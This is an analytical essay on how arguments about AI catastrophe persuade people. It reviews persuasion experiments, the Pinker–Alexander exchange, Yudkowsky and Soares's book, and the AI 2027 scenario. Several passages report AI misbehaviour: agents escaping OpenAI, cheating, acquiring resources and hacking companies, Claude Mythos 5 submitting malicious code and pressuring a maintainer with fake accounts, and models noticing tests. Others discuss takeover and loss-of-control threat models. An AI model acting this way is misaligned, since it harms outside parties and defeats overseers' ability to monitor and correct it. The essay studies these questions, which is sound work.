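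Audiences may respond differently when they hear both sides in full. At the Munk Debate in June 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, while LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark at the start. LeCun and Mitchell gained a few percentage points by the end, but the voting system failed and some people may not have voted again by email, so the change may mean little.

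AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI is to cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

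One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. The poll introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about AI's contribution to music production, so it should have had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Participants still rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, and two of the real arguments did worse than the decoy at raising estimates. How compelling people find an argument is therefore a poor guide to whether it gives them a reason to change their minds.

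The argument from expert opinion did worst. As a commenter pointed out, it gave 5% as an example of the chance experts assign to extinction. The average participant had started at 24%, so the argument may have reasonably made some people less worried.

In an earlier, smaller round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. This fits people's tendency to lean towards the side they have heard, although the comparison is between separate rounds, not randomly assigned groups. A commenter suggested adding a response to each counterargument. If estimates then rose again, readers may just be following whichever side they read last.

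Researchers can find much larger effects if they ask people whether an argument has changed their minds. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot experiment in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, and 79% reported being more concerned. That is about four times the share who raised their estimates in AI Impacts' main poll. The experiment and the poll used different materials, but they also asked different questions, and people who are asked whether a warning has made them more concerned can guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

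### Randomly assigned readings

Random assignment makes it possible to compare one argument with another. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, and gave each of them one of four readings at random:

- an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about the difficulty of giving AI the right goals
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy's warning about several technologies
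- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid account of the near future
- a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman AI and served as the neutral baseline

Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The 87 who continued past the reading became slightly more concerned on average, but this change and the differences between readings could have been due to chance, so the vivid account had no clear advantage over the neutral article. The experts found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. When Field asked what was implausible about the readings, one expert said, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

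Field suggests that the experts barely moved because they had settled worldviews. Not all of them were familiar with the arguments for danger, and 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. So people who are unfamiliar with the arguments are not always easy to persuade.

But Field's experiment was too small to rule out useful differences between the readings. If the 87 people were divided evenly, each group had about 22. Comparing two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, and most messages have smaller effects.

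People sometimes change their views on AI after reading about its dangers. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major societal harms from AI. Afterwards, participants saw AI's effect on society less favourably and had less faith in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI had changed. The researchers compared answers from the same group before and after reading, so some of the shift could come from answering twice, but they mainly wanted to confirm that a single reading could change opinions at all.

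*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect on a ten-point scale was less certain. People in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential catastrophes.

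The headlines about AI's benefits are the closest these studies come to a large randomised test of reassurance, but the headlines were not arguments that AI will be safe. A reader can believe that AI will help doctors and also that it may escape human control. The published results mainly concern whether warnings about extinction distract people from other harms, and don't clearly show whether the headlines about benefits made extinction seem less likely. There seems to be no comparable experiment on the claim that engineers will make AI safe as they made aircraft safe, so nobody knows whether short arguments for safety are more persuasive than short arguments for danger.

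Short warnings about extinction are not especially popular, either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages of similar length on 1,063 Americans. In each round, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, and they conclude that campaigners should talk about more immediate harms. But their method measures which messages people prefer, and AI Impacts' decoy shows that such preferences can be far from what people believe. A parent might find a message about children more compelling without thinking extinction any less likely.

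### Stories about the reader's own life

If scenarios persuade people by making a distant danger easy to imagine, a story about their own lives should persuade them more. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The As-If Machine* with two other policy problems. Their software asks people about their circumstances, begins a story about them, and suggests words as they continue it. In the first experiment, 1,007 people took part, and the story was about cuts to medical training grants that left the writer waiting 14 months for a specialist. In the second, which had 894 people, the story was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the writer's day. For comparison, some people read an expert-written story on the same subject, and others used the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

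Writing a personal story made the problem feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. It also increased policy support more than the expert's story did, but by only 0.16 standard deviations for science funding, compared with 0.54 for satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people's opinions about science funding were more settled, partly because it had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years. A study the size of Field's could easily have missed even the 0.54 effect.

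People who knew little about science funding changed their attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations relative to the expert's story, while those who knew more hardly changed. Newcomers in the satellite experiment also tended to change their attitudes more, though the difference was less clear. So the pattern among newcomers at Harvard can also appear in randomised experiments and on topics other than AI.

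Specific details made the stories vivid but also gave some people a reason to doubt them. In the first experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common thing people praised and the second most common thing they criticised. In the second experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The scenario experiments with forecasters measured only average estimates, which can hide this kind of disagreement. A precise date or weapon in a story about AI might likewise help some readers imagine a catastrophe while giving others a reason to dismiss it.

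People can feel close to a problem without thinking it is likely. Participants rated how relevant and imaginable the consequences were and which policies they supported, but the main measures did not include how likely they thought a satellite attack was. Someone could reasonably support more spending after realising how much they depend on satellites, without changing their estimate of the chance of an attack.

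### Facts make arguments more persuasive

If people found arguments convincing just because they mention few facts, removing facts should make an argument more persuasive. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found the opposite with conspiracy theories. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then tried to talk them out of it. The first experiment, with 1,290 people, included these versions:

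| Instructions to the AI | Average fall in belief, points |
|---|---|
| Argue against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
| Inform people rather than persuade them | 11.6 |
| Keep replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

The short version used 588 words per conversation and made about 18 factual claims, while the standard version used 1,226 words and made about 26. The short version therefore made about three claims per 100 words, compared with about two in the standard version. Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points between versions, so shortening the replies might have made them slightly more or less persuasive. In their second experiment, a single message reduced belief by 11.8 points, a full conversation by 14.6, and a conversation about something unrelated by 1.4.

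In the version without facts, the AI still told people the theory was false, but it also left out reasoning and sources, told more stories, and appealed more to empathy. The experiment therefore can't show which omission mattered most. Still, confidently stating a conclusion and illustrating it with stories was much less effective than giving reasons.

Research on political persuasion has found similar results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models try to persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological techniques, such as framing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Across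 instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

These claims were often wrong. When told to concentrate on information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in only 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points, with about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

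They found no sign that the errors themselves made the models more persuasive. Telling one model to use made-up information led it to make more false claims but did not make it more persuasive. It seems more likely that models make more mistakes when they make more claims, and that listeners respond to the claims without being able to check them. Any persuasion that came from false claims was unearned. People can therefore be too easily persuaded by an argument that seems full of facts, as well as by one that has hardly any.

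### Facts in an argument and facts about its conclusion

The results on conspiracy theories and politics count against the idea that arguments citing little evidence are usually the most persuasive. They are less relevant to the idea that arguments persuade because few known facts constrain them. Costello and colleagues changed how many facts the AI mentioned, but the facts available about each conspiracy theory stayed the same. A speaker can also cite dozens of true facts to support a conclusion even if none of them tests it.

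Another difference is that conspiracy theories are about past events, which people can investigate, while AI catastrophe is a prediction about the future. If someone thinks the Moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave, the chatbot could explain that a horizontal rod held the flag out. Nobody can offer a similar fact about a superhuman AI. The participants in Costello and colleagues' study also began about 80% sure of their theories, most of which were probably false, so becoming less sure usually made their beliefs more accurate. If someone thinks AI catastrophe is 50% likely, nobody knows whether a higher or lower estimate would be more accurate.

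Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with political opinions, many of which depend on values as well as facts. People may agree more with a policy because they learned of a benefit they care about. We can't infer from these results how much a similar number of facts would change their estimate of a probability.

If the findings apply, they suggest that arguments about AI will be most persuasive when they contain many facts about premises people can observe. Someone warning of catastrophe can list impressive recent achievements by AI models, and someone offering reassurance can list improvements in aviation safety. Listeners may then also become more confident that AI will seize control, or that we will survive mistakes with it, even though the speaker has offered hardly any evidence for either claim.

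### Has anyone tested simplicity itself?

No published study appears to have varied the simplicity of an AI risk argument while keeping its evidence the same. AI Impacts varied whether readers saw counterarguments, and Field compared passages that differed in author, subject, style and evidence. Costello and colleagues shortened an AI's replies on a different subject, but a shorter reply can contain just as many assumptions.

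Hou and colleagues' main experiment came closest in method. They edited articles about AI into two versions with the same content, one of which described the software in human terms. For example, it referred to how models "think", while the other version referred to the mechanisms behind them. The 718 readers gave similar answers whichever version they read. The results favoured wording having no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. A similar experiment could vary the number of unexplained assumptions instead of the wording.

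For example, researchers could write two accounts of how people lose control of AI that are equally long, equally easy to read, and cite the same observations. In the simpler account, AI avoids correction, gains resources and defeats attempts to stop it because of its superior planning ability. In the other, each of these three events has a separate, unrelated cause. Researchers could also write a matching pair of arguments for safety, one explaining success by good engineering practice alone and the other by three unrelated causes.

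Readers should find the simpler account somewhat more probable, so preferring it is not in itself a mistake. The researchers could ask other participants how likely each cause is. If those participants put each cause at 70%, and the causes are independent and the ones in each account are enough to produce the outcome, the one-cause account has a probability of 70% and the three-cause account 34%. Readers would then be about right to rate the simpler account as twice as probable, but five times would be too high.

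The researchers could also test whether simple arguments persuade because there are few facts to check them against. They would teach half the readers several relevant facts beforehand, including some that fit the simple account badly. If simplicity then mattered less to those readers than to the rest, a lack of facts would be part of the reason simple arguments persuade.

A study would need about 400 people per version to detect an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations for the simpler account. It would need nearly 800 per version, or about 6,300 people across all eight versions, to detect an equally large change in that advantage when readers know more facts. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that for their study of headlines.

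## Short arguments for danger and for safety in the public debate

Pinker and Alexander debated AI risk in a series of open letters in the autumn of 2026 and disagreed even about how complicated the case for danger is. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and then throw in "one dubious assumption after another". In October 2026 Alexander wrote that his argument requires "nothing more complicated" than the steady improvement of models.

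Alexander and Pinker were counting the steps to different conclusions. Alexander's short argument leads to AI that is more intelligent than people. The long chain that Pinker objected to continues from there to human extinction. Both can be right about the number of steps, but a reader who finds the short argument convincing may feel it has established more than it has.

### Growing ability and limited mechanisms

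Pinker's September letter gave four arguments. Alexander quotes the first, that people who fear AI wrongly treat intelligence as a quantity of power that they can extrapolate from animals to humans to AI.

| | Alexander: AI will surpass us | Pinker: intelligence is a set of mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Stated premises | Each generation of AI is more capable than the last. Nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop at or below human level. | Any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others. It can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. |
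| Unstated premises | Companies can keep paying for progress. AI improves at whatever matters for holding power, and not just at what companies measure. | AI will stay bad at something it would need to take control. It won't get the knowledge it needs from people's records or from its own experiments. |
| Facts that would count against it | A long halt in progress, or models that improve at exams but not at long projects | AI that outperforms specialists in most fields at once, or that makes discoveries by running its own experiments |

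Alexander concedes that AI progress will level off eventually. He argues that if the limit could be anywhere on a long scale of ability, it probably isn't in the short stretch between today's models and humans. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the scale is long and that AI will keep improving at tasks for which companies have little training data, such as running an organisation for years.

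He also has evidence against Pinker's claim that intelligence isn't a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. The AI models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. The next model will therefore probably improve at many things together, though it may still be worse than people at some.

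But being worse than people at some things may not keep AI from taking control. People are worse than dogs at smelling and worse than bats at catching moths in the dark, yet they have power over both. Pinker's first premise would be reassuring only if he named an ability that AI needs to take control and won't have.

The premise about knowledge is a better candidate. An AI can't work out by thought alone how a new virus will spread or how a government will respond to a threat. The AI solution of Navier–Stokes doesn't count against this, because mathematicians don't need experiments. But developers already train AI on records of people's observations and often give it tools to act in the world.

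The exchange later turned to who would keep control. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that awards points to each man, Robbins (2026) summarises Pinker as arguing that AI's reliance on people for chips and electricity is insurance against an apocalypse. In Robbins's summary, Alexander expects people to hand over that control. Both are predictions about what companies and governments will do, so a better or worse AI model would not settle them.

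### The record so far

Pinker and Aaronson had already disagreed in 2022, when they debated by email whether larger language models would stop making GPT-3's mistakes. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) recalls that Pinker was among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Alexander was more impressed by its abilities.

| Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
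| Larger models will avoid the simple mistakes of earlier ones (Alexander, 2022) | Right |
| They probably won't (Pinker, 2022) | Wrong |
| AI probably won't improve exponentially (Pinker, 2023) | Wrong for the length of software tasks that AI can finish |
| AI will probably always beat people at some tasks and not others (Pinker, 2023) | True so far, but the prediction has no end date |

Alexander clearly did better, but every prediction in the table is about what AI can do. None tested whether AI will have dangerous goals or whether people will be able to control it.

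Pinker's predictions were also somewhat hard to prove wrong. In his 2022 contribution to *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it" about the larger models, and added that success wouldn't show that they were approaching general intelligence. He called the idea of such an intelligence incoherent in the interview that *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI Feb 2023* discusses. If so, no achievement could show that AI had reached it. People who warn of catastrophe face the same complaint, that nothing AI does could count against their view.

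The dates for the main predictions of catastrophe haven't passed yet. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 gave perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally within a year, whether through death, enslavement or side effects such as war. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. His lack of retirement saving is good evidence that he believes this, but it isn't good evidence that the prediction is correct.

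These forecasts will be hard to score even after their deadlines pass. Someone who starts out thinking that Shlegeris's 20% and a rival forecast of almost zero are equally likely to be right should still give Shlegeris's forecast about a 44% chance after a normal year, because such a year has an 80% probability under the first forecast and nearly 100% under the second. Ten years of survival would be stronger evidence against Soares's forecast, with a likelihood ratio of at least 2 to 1.

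### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares reach a much stronger conclusion than Alexander in their book of September 2025. From the passages that Barnett and colleagues quote and the chapter summary by S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, the core argument has five steps:

1. Developers train an AI by adjusting it until it behaves as they want, and don't choose its preferences directly.
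2. The preferences it ends up with have no simple relation to what the developers intended.
3. A very capable AI with such preferences would act in ways that leave no room for human survival.
4. It would win any conflict with people.
5. Developers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and those methods must then work the first time on AI that isn't.

The argument depends heavily on its second step, where the book says that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict" and also "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The first claim doesn't imply the second. A forecaster who can't predict the weather a month ahead doesn't conclude that it almost certainly won't rain. Getting from the first claim to the second requires a further premise, that preferences we could live with are a tiny share of those that training might produce.

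Barnett and colleagues deny that premise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. But natural selection can change only an animal's genes, while training adjusts every connection in an AI's network, so Barnett and colleagues think a child's upbringing is the better comparison. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay objected that developers don't have such fine control, because they set a simple target and a simple rule for adjusting the network. Researchers can't settle by analogy how closely an AI's preferences follow its training. They would need to measure how often trained behaviour persists in situations unlike those in training.

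*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, states the case more modestly. It says that superintelligent AI is "very likely" to be goal-oriented and "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals. Even if each premise were 90% likely and the two were independent, there would be a 19% chance that at least one is false, and the book's title does not reflect that uncertainty.

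### Is the argument unfalsifiable?

Barnett and colleagues accept that nobody can produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but argue that a theory about how training works should also make predictions about the AI we already have. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. The book's response is that friendly behaviour reveals little about an AI's real motives. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office.

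S.K. answers that current models couldn't survive without people or take over, so they would gain nothing by trying. This is a fair reply, because if both theories predict that weak AI won't attempt a takeover, the absence of attempts favours neither. But it also means that years of good behaviour could never be strong evidence of safety, which is why critics ask what other evidence would be.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite behaviour that they think supports their argument, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or encouraged users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human failings, and so count against the claim that AIs have "alien" drives. This may show that the drives aren't alien without showing that they are safe, since, as another commenter pointed out, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

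Whether the list of bad behaviour is strong evidence depends on how likely each theory made that behaviour beforehand. Suppose the book's theory gave serious misconduct a 90% probability and its rival gave it 30%. Misconduct then favours the book by 3 to 1, but good behaviour would have favoured the rival by 7 to 1. If the probabilities were 30% and 10%, misconduct would still favour the book by 3 to 1, but good behaviour would have favoured the rival by only about 1.3 to 1. A writer who cites misconduct as a success for the theory, and also says that good behaviour would have meant little, is assuming probabilities like the second pair. This is legitimate only if the writer didn't treat misconduct as nearly certain beforehand.

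Some of the misconduct, where AI found loopholes in its instructions, was also predictable without the theory. A commenter noted that researchers had described such behaviour in 1998, when a program rewarded for cycling towards a target learned to ride in circles. Everyone in the field could have expected it, so it doesn't by itself favour Yudkowsky and Soares over their peers.

### Do facts about today's AI matter?

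Another defence of the danger argument is that it was never about current systems. One commenter in the same discussion said many AI risk arguments are "necessarily logical rather than empirical", because the worrying behaviour may appear only in very capable AI. Critics see this as a way of shielding the argument from evidence. One participant mentioned that the philosopher Will MacAskill and the writer Clara Collier had complained the book changed too little in response to a decade of advances in AI.

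The premise that training produces harmful preferences is an empirical claim, so logic alone can't establish it. Today's AI models come from the same kind of training process, so facts about them are relevant to the argument, though they are weak evidence about a far more capable system.

Anyone who argues that friendly chatbots are no evidence about superintelligence has to say the same about chatbots that blackmail people. And anyone who reassures people by pointing out that models have become more obedient from GPT-1 to GPT-5, as Barnett and colleagues do, can't dismiss newer models' misconduct as irrelevant.

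More AI misconduct has occurred since Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025. In the post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and reached the internet. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and in July they began hacking other companies.

In another incident that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. The institute had left internet access on and safeguards against hacking off.

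These incidents are better evidence for the danger argument than cheating alone. Instrumental convergence implies that AI agents would seek resources, and the OpenAI agents did. The incidents also make it much harder to argue that AI misbehaves only in stories or when people trick it. But they don't test whether a more capable AI could keep control against organised opposition, and they don't come close to supporting the word "everyone" in the title.

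### Short arguments for safety

People who think the danger is exaggerated have short arguments too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) analyses three that are common in the media: that talk of extinction is a distraction, that the real problem is human frailty, and that there will be checkpoints at which people can intervene.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more say over policy, and draws politicians' attention to future AI. The second is that if it does these things, it distracts from the harm that AI does today. They find no evidence that such talk caused the rise in investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could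 explain both the funding and the worry about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with news headlines also count against the claim that warnings about extinction distract the public.

Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely, and someone could accept all of it and still put the risk at 50%. It has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence about the risk, so any listener who becomes less worried about extinction after hearing it has been persuaded too much.

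A related argument is that the warnings are marketing. The technology critic Paris Marx, cited by wennerberg, has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that makes companies' products seem powerful. This argument can be tested, because it implies that experts with no company to promote should be less worried. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere but much weaker evidence that they are correct, since sincere researchers may have relied on the same few arguments.

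People who argue from human frailty usually say that the danger lies in those who build and use AI, not in the AI itself. The unstated premise is that human failings can't lead to extinction. Swoboda and colleagues describe two main routes to extinction, one of which is accidents and deliberate misuse, such as someone using AI to design a pathogen. If the frailty argument is right, that route matters more, and the total risk may be unchanged.

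The checkpoints argument, which does address the risk, is that AI will become dangerous gradually, so people will have chances to notice problems and correct them. Barnett and colleagues defend a version of it by comparing AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which it can resist control in some circumstances and not others. The unstated premises are that people will notice the problems in time and that corrections made at that stage will still work later.

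The events of 2026 support part of this. AI did misbehave while it was too weak to do lasting damage, and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often when it replayed the scenario. However, the newer models more often said that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests. People were also slow to learn what had happened at OpenAI. By Yudkowsky and colleagues' account, agents got out in May, the company disclosed it only at the end of July, and in August the incident proved much worse than the first announcements implied.

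The replays also bear on Melanie Mitchell's expectation, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, that a superintelligent system would care about our values, including that killing all humans is wrong. When the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 separately, it often said that the attack would be harmful, but telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less. So a model can recognise that an action is wrong and do it anyway, and Mitchell's argument needs some reason why greater intelligence would change that.

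### Arguments that survive in a community

Pinker also accused people who worry about AI of sharing a "bad epistemic habit" with the rationalist and effective altruist communities. A community can make an argument look better than it is without anyone being dishonest. Suppose 100,000 people hear a worthless argument and 5% find it convincing. If those 5,000 start a forum, a visitor will meet thousands of thoughtful people who all independently judged the argument sound, and none of the 95,000 who were unconvinced. Members will then repeat the versions of the argument that other members liked, and their agreement will look like further support.

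Sceptics select one another in the same way. At a talk by Marx, wennerberg asked why people worried about extinction and people protesting against data centres have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. Someone in that room could easily have concluded, without hearing any argument against the worry, that it was too silly to examine. In both cases, it would be useful to know how many people considered the argument and rejected it, and why, but a forum or an audience can't learn that by counting its own members.

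The way a group chooses its arguments is a reason to give less weight to its members' agreement, but it isn't a reason to think their conclusion is false. Many of the people who expected language models to keep improving belonged to the groups that Pinker criticised, and their prediction was more accurate than his.

### Which premises have direct evidence

| Premise | Direct evidence by December 2026 | What nobody has observed |
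|---|---|---|
| AI keeps becoming more capable | Strong | AI that outperforms people at everything needed to hold power |
| AI does things its developers didn't intend | Strong, from tests and real incidents | Whether this reflects lasting goals or reactions to particular situations |
| AI seeks resources and avoids restrictions | Some, from the 2026 incidents | AI that does so successfully against a determined government |
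| Misconduct leads to a lasting loss of control | None | Any case in which people lost control for good |
| A lasting loss of control leads to extinction | None | Any case at all |
| Developers can reduce misconduct | Some, from newer models | Whether the improvement holds when AI doesn't suspect a test |
| People notice problems in time | Mixed: they found the 2026 incidents, but slowly | Whether they would notice a more capable AI that was hiding |
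| Corrections keep working on AI more capable than people | None | Any such AI |

The first five rows cover the argument for danger, and the last three cover the argument for safety. The evidence for both is limited to AI that is no more capable than the people trying to control it.

Evidence about the missing steps could arrive before a catastrophe. If an AI kept running for months while its developer and a government tried to shut it down, that would strongly support the danger argument, even if nobody died. If several capable AIs escaped and people shut each of them down within days, that would support the checkpoints argument, especially if the later ones were more capable and no harder to stop. Researchers could stage such a contest on an isolated network, but making it more realistic would also make losing more dangerous.

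## Narrative scenarios of AI catastrophe

Nobody has observed the events in the last steps of the argument for danger, so any description of them has to be invented. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). Pinker quotes its account of human extinction at the start of his essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland has an unusually good record in forecasting contests.

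"AI 2027" opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants. By early 2026 a fictional American company called OpenBrain is using AI to improve its algorithms 50% faster. In 2027 China steals OpenBrain's model, AI takes over the company's research, and by December it far surpasses the best people at every cognitive task. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company continues without slowing down. The AI spends two years directing the construction of robots and factories, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to safer methods and people survive.

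The authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from over 100 people. They finished the race ending first, then wrote the other ending from roughly the same starting point. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland says they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

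By Lifland's account, the story follows only partly from the supporting forecasts on the website, though a reader could easily assume that it follows from them entirely. The authors finished most of the forecast of computing power early and copied it into the story. For the AI's goals, they listed several hypotheses and used the most likely one, though he recalls giving it a probability of only 10% or 20%. The forecasts of dates mainly explained the authors' reasoning rather than setting the story's dates, because moving events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander likewise writes that the team kept 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change".

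### The most likely year and the median

The other reason for keeping 2027 was that Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely single year. He gave a 50% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually everything by 2028, and Lifland gave the same chance by 2031.

When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, its median is later than its most likely year. Suppose someone gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that the AI arrives by the end of that year is only 30%. The total first passes 50% in 2029, which is the median. Alexander, whose own median was also later than 2027, suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably go more slowly.

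Many readers missed this distinction, which the title doesn't suggest. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), AI Futures Project complains that the *Guardian* and other newspapers implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Several also compared the group's old most likely year with newer figures of a different kind, which exaggerated how much it had changed its mind. The group admits that it hadn't displayed its medians very prominently.

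### Details that can turn out wrong

Some of the scenario's details are predictions that anyone can check, and others only make the story vivid. A few are essential to the catastrophe but impossible to check yet.

| Detail | Can anyone check it? | Does the catastrophe depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a test of fixing software by mid-2025 | Yes: the best score was 74.5% | Only as a sign of how fast AI is improving |
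| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year in 2025 | Yes: OpenAI's reached about $20 billion | Only as a sign of investment |
| China starts merging its AI companies' research in mid-2026 | Yes: it apparently hasn't | Partly, because the race with China is a reason not to slow down |
| AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year | Not before 2027 | Yes, for the story's speed |
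| AI hides goals that conflict with ours | Not reliably with current methods | Yes |
| AI kills people with biological weapons and a chemical spray | Not beforehand | No |

Lifland says the outcome no longer depends on any particular weapon once people have put a hostile AI in charge of everything. He also puts the chance that such an AI would kill everyone below 50%, because keeping people alive would take few of its resources, and he recalls that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. So the passage readers are most likely to remember describes an outcome that many of them thought was about as likely as not, even if AI took over.

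### How the predictions have done

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project assessed its own forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. The leading company reached a value of $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June, and its lead over American rivals was at most two months instead of the predicted three to nine.

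In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the story's pace, a milestone the story places 20 months after publication would take about 27 months. The authors counted China's failure to centralise its research as a miss. Their largest numerical error was predicting that public attention to AI would rise, when the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no change. They now wonder whether the survey was a bad measure, since AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year earlier. They may be right, but a critic could reinterpret the successful predictions in the same way.

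The overall percentage depends on how the predictions are counted. Averaging categories of prediction gives 65%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%. The authors prefer the first method because seven of the 15 were about computing power. In August they dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had been too high, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the change in method. Measuring pace also assumes that the story has events in the right order, so any improvement in AI will make the story seem on course but late.

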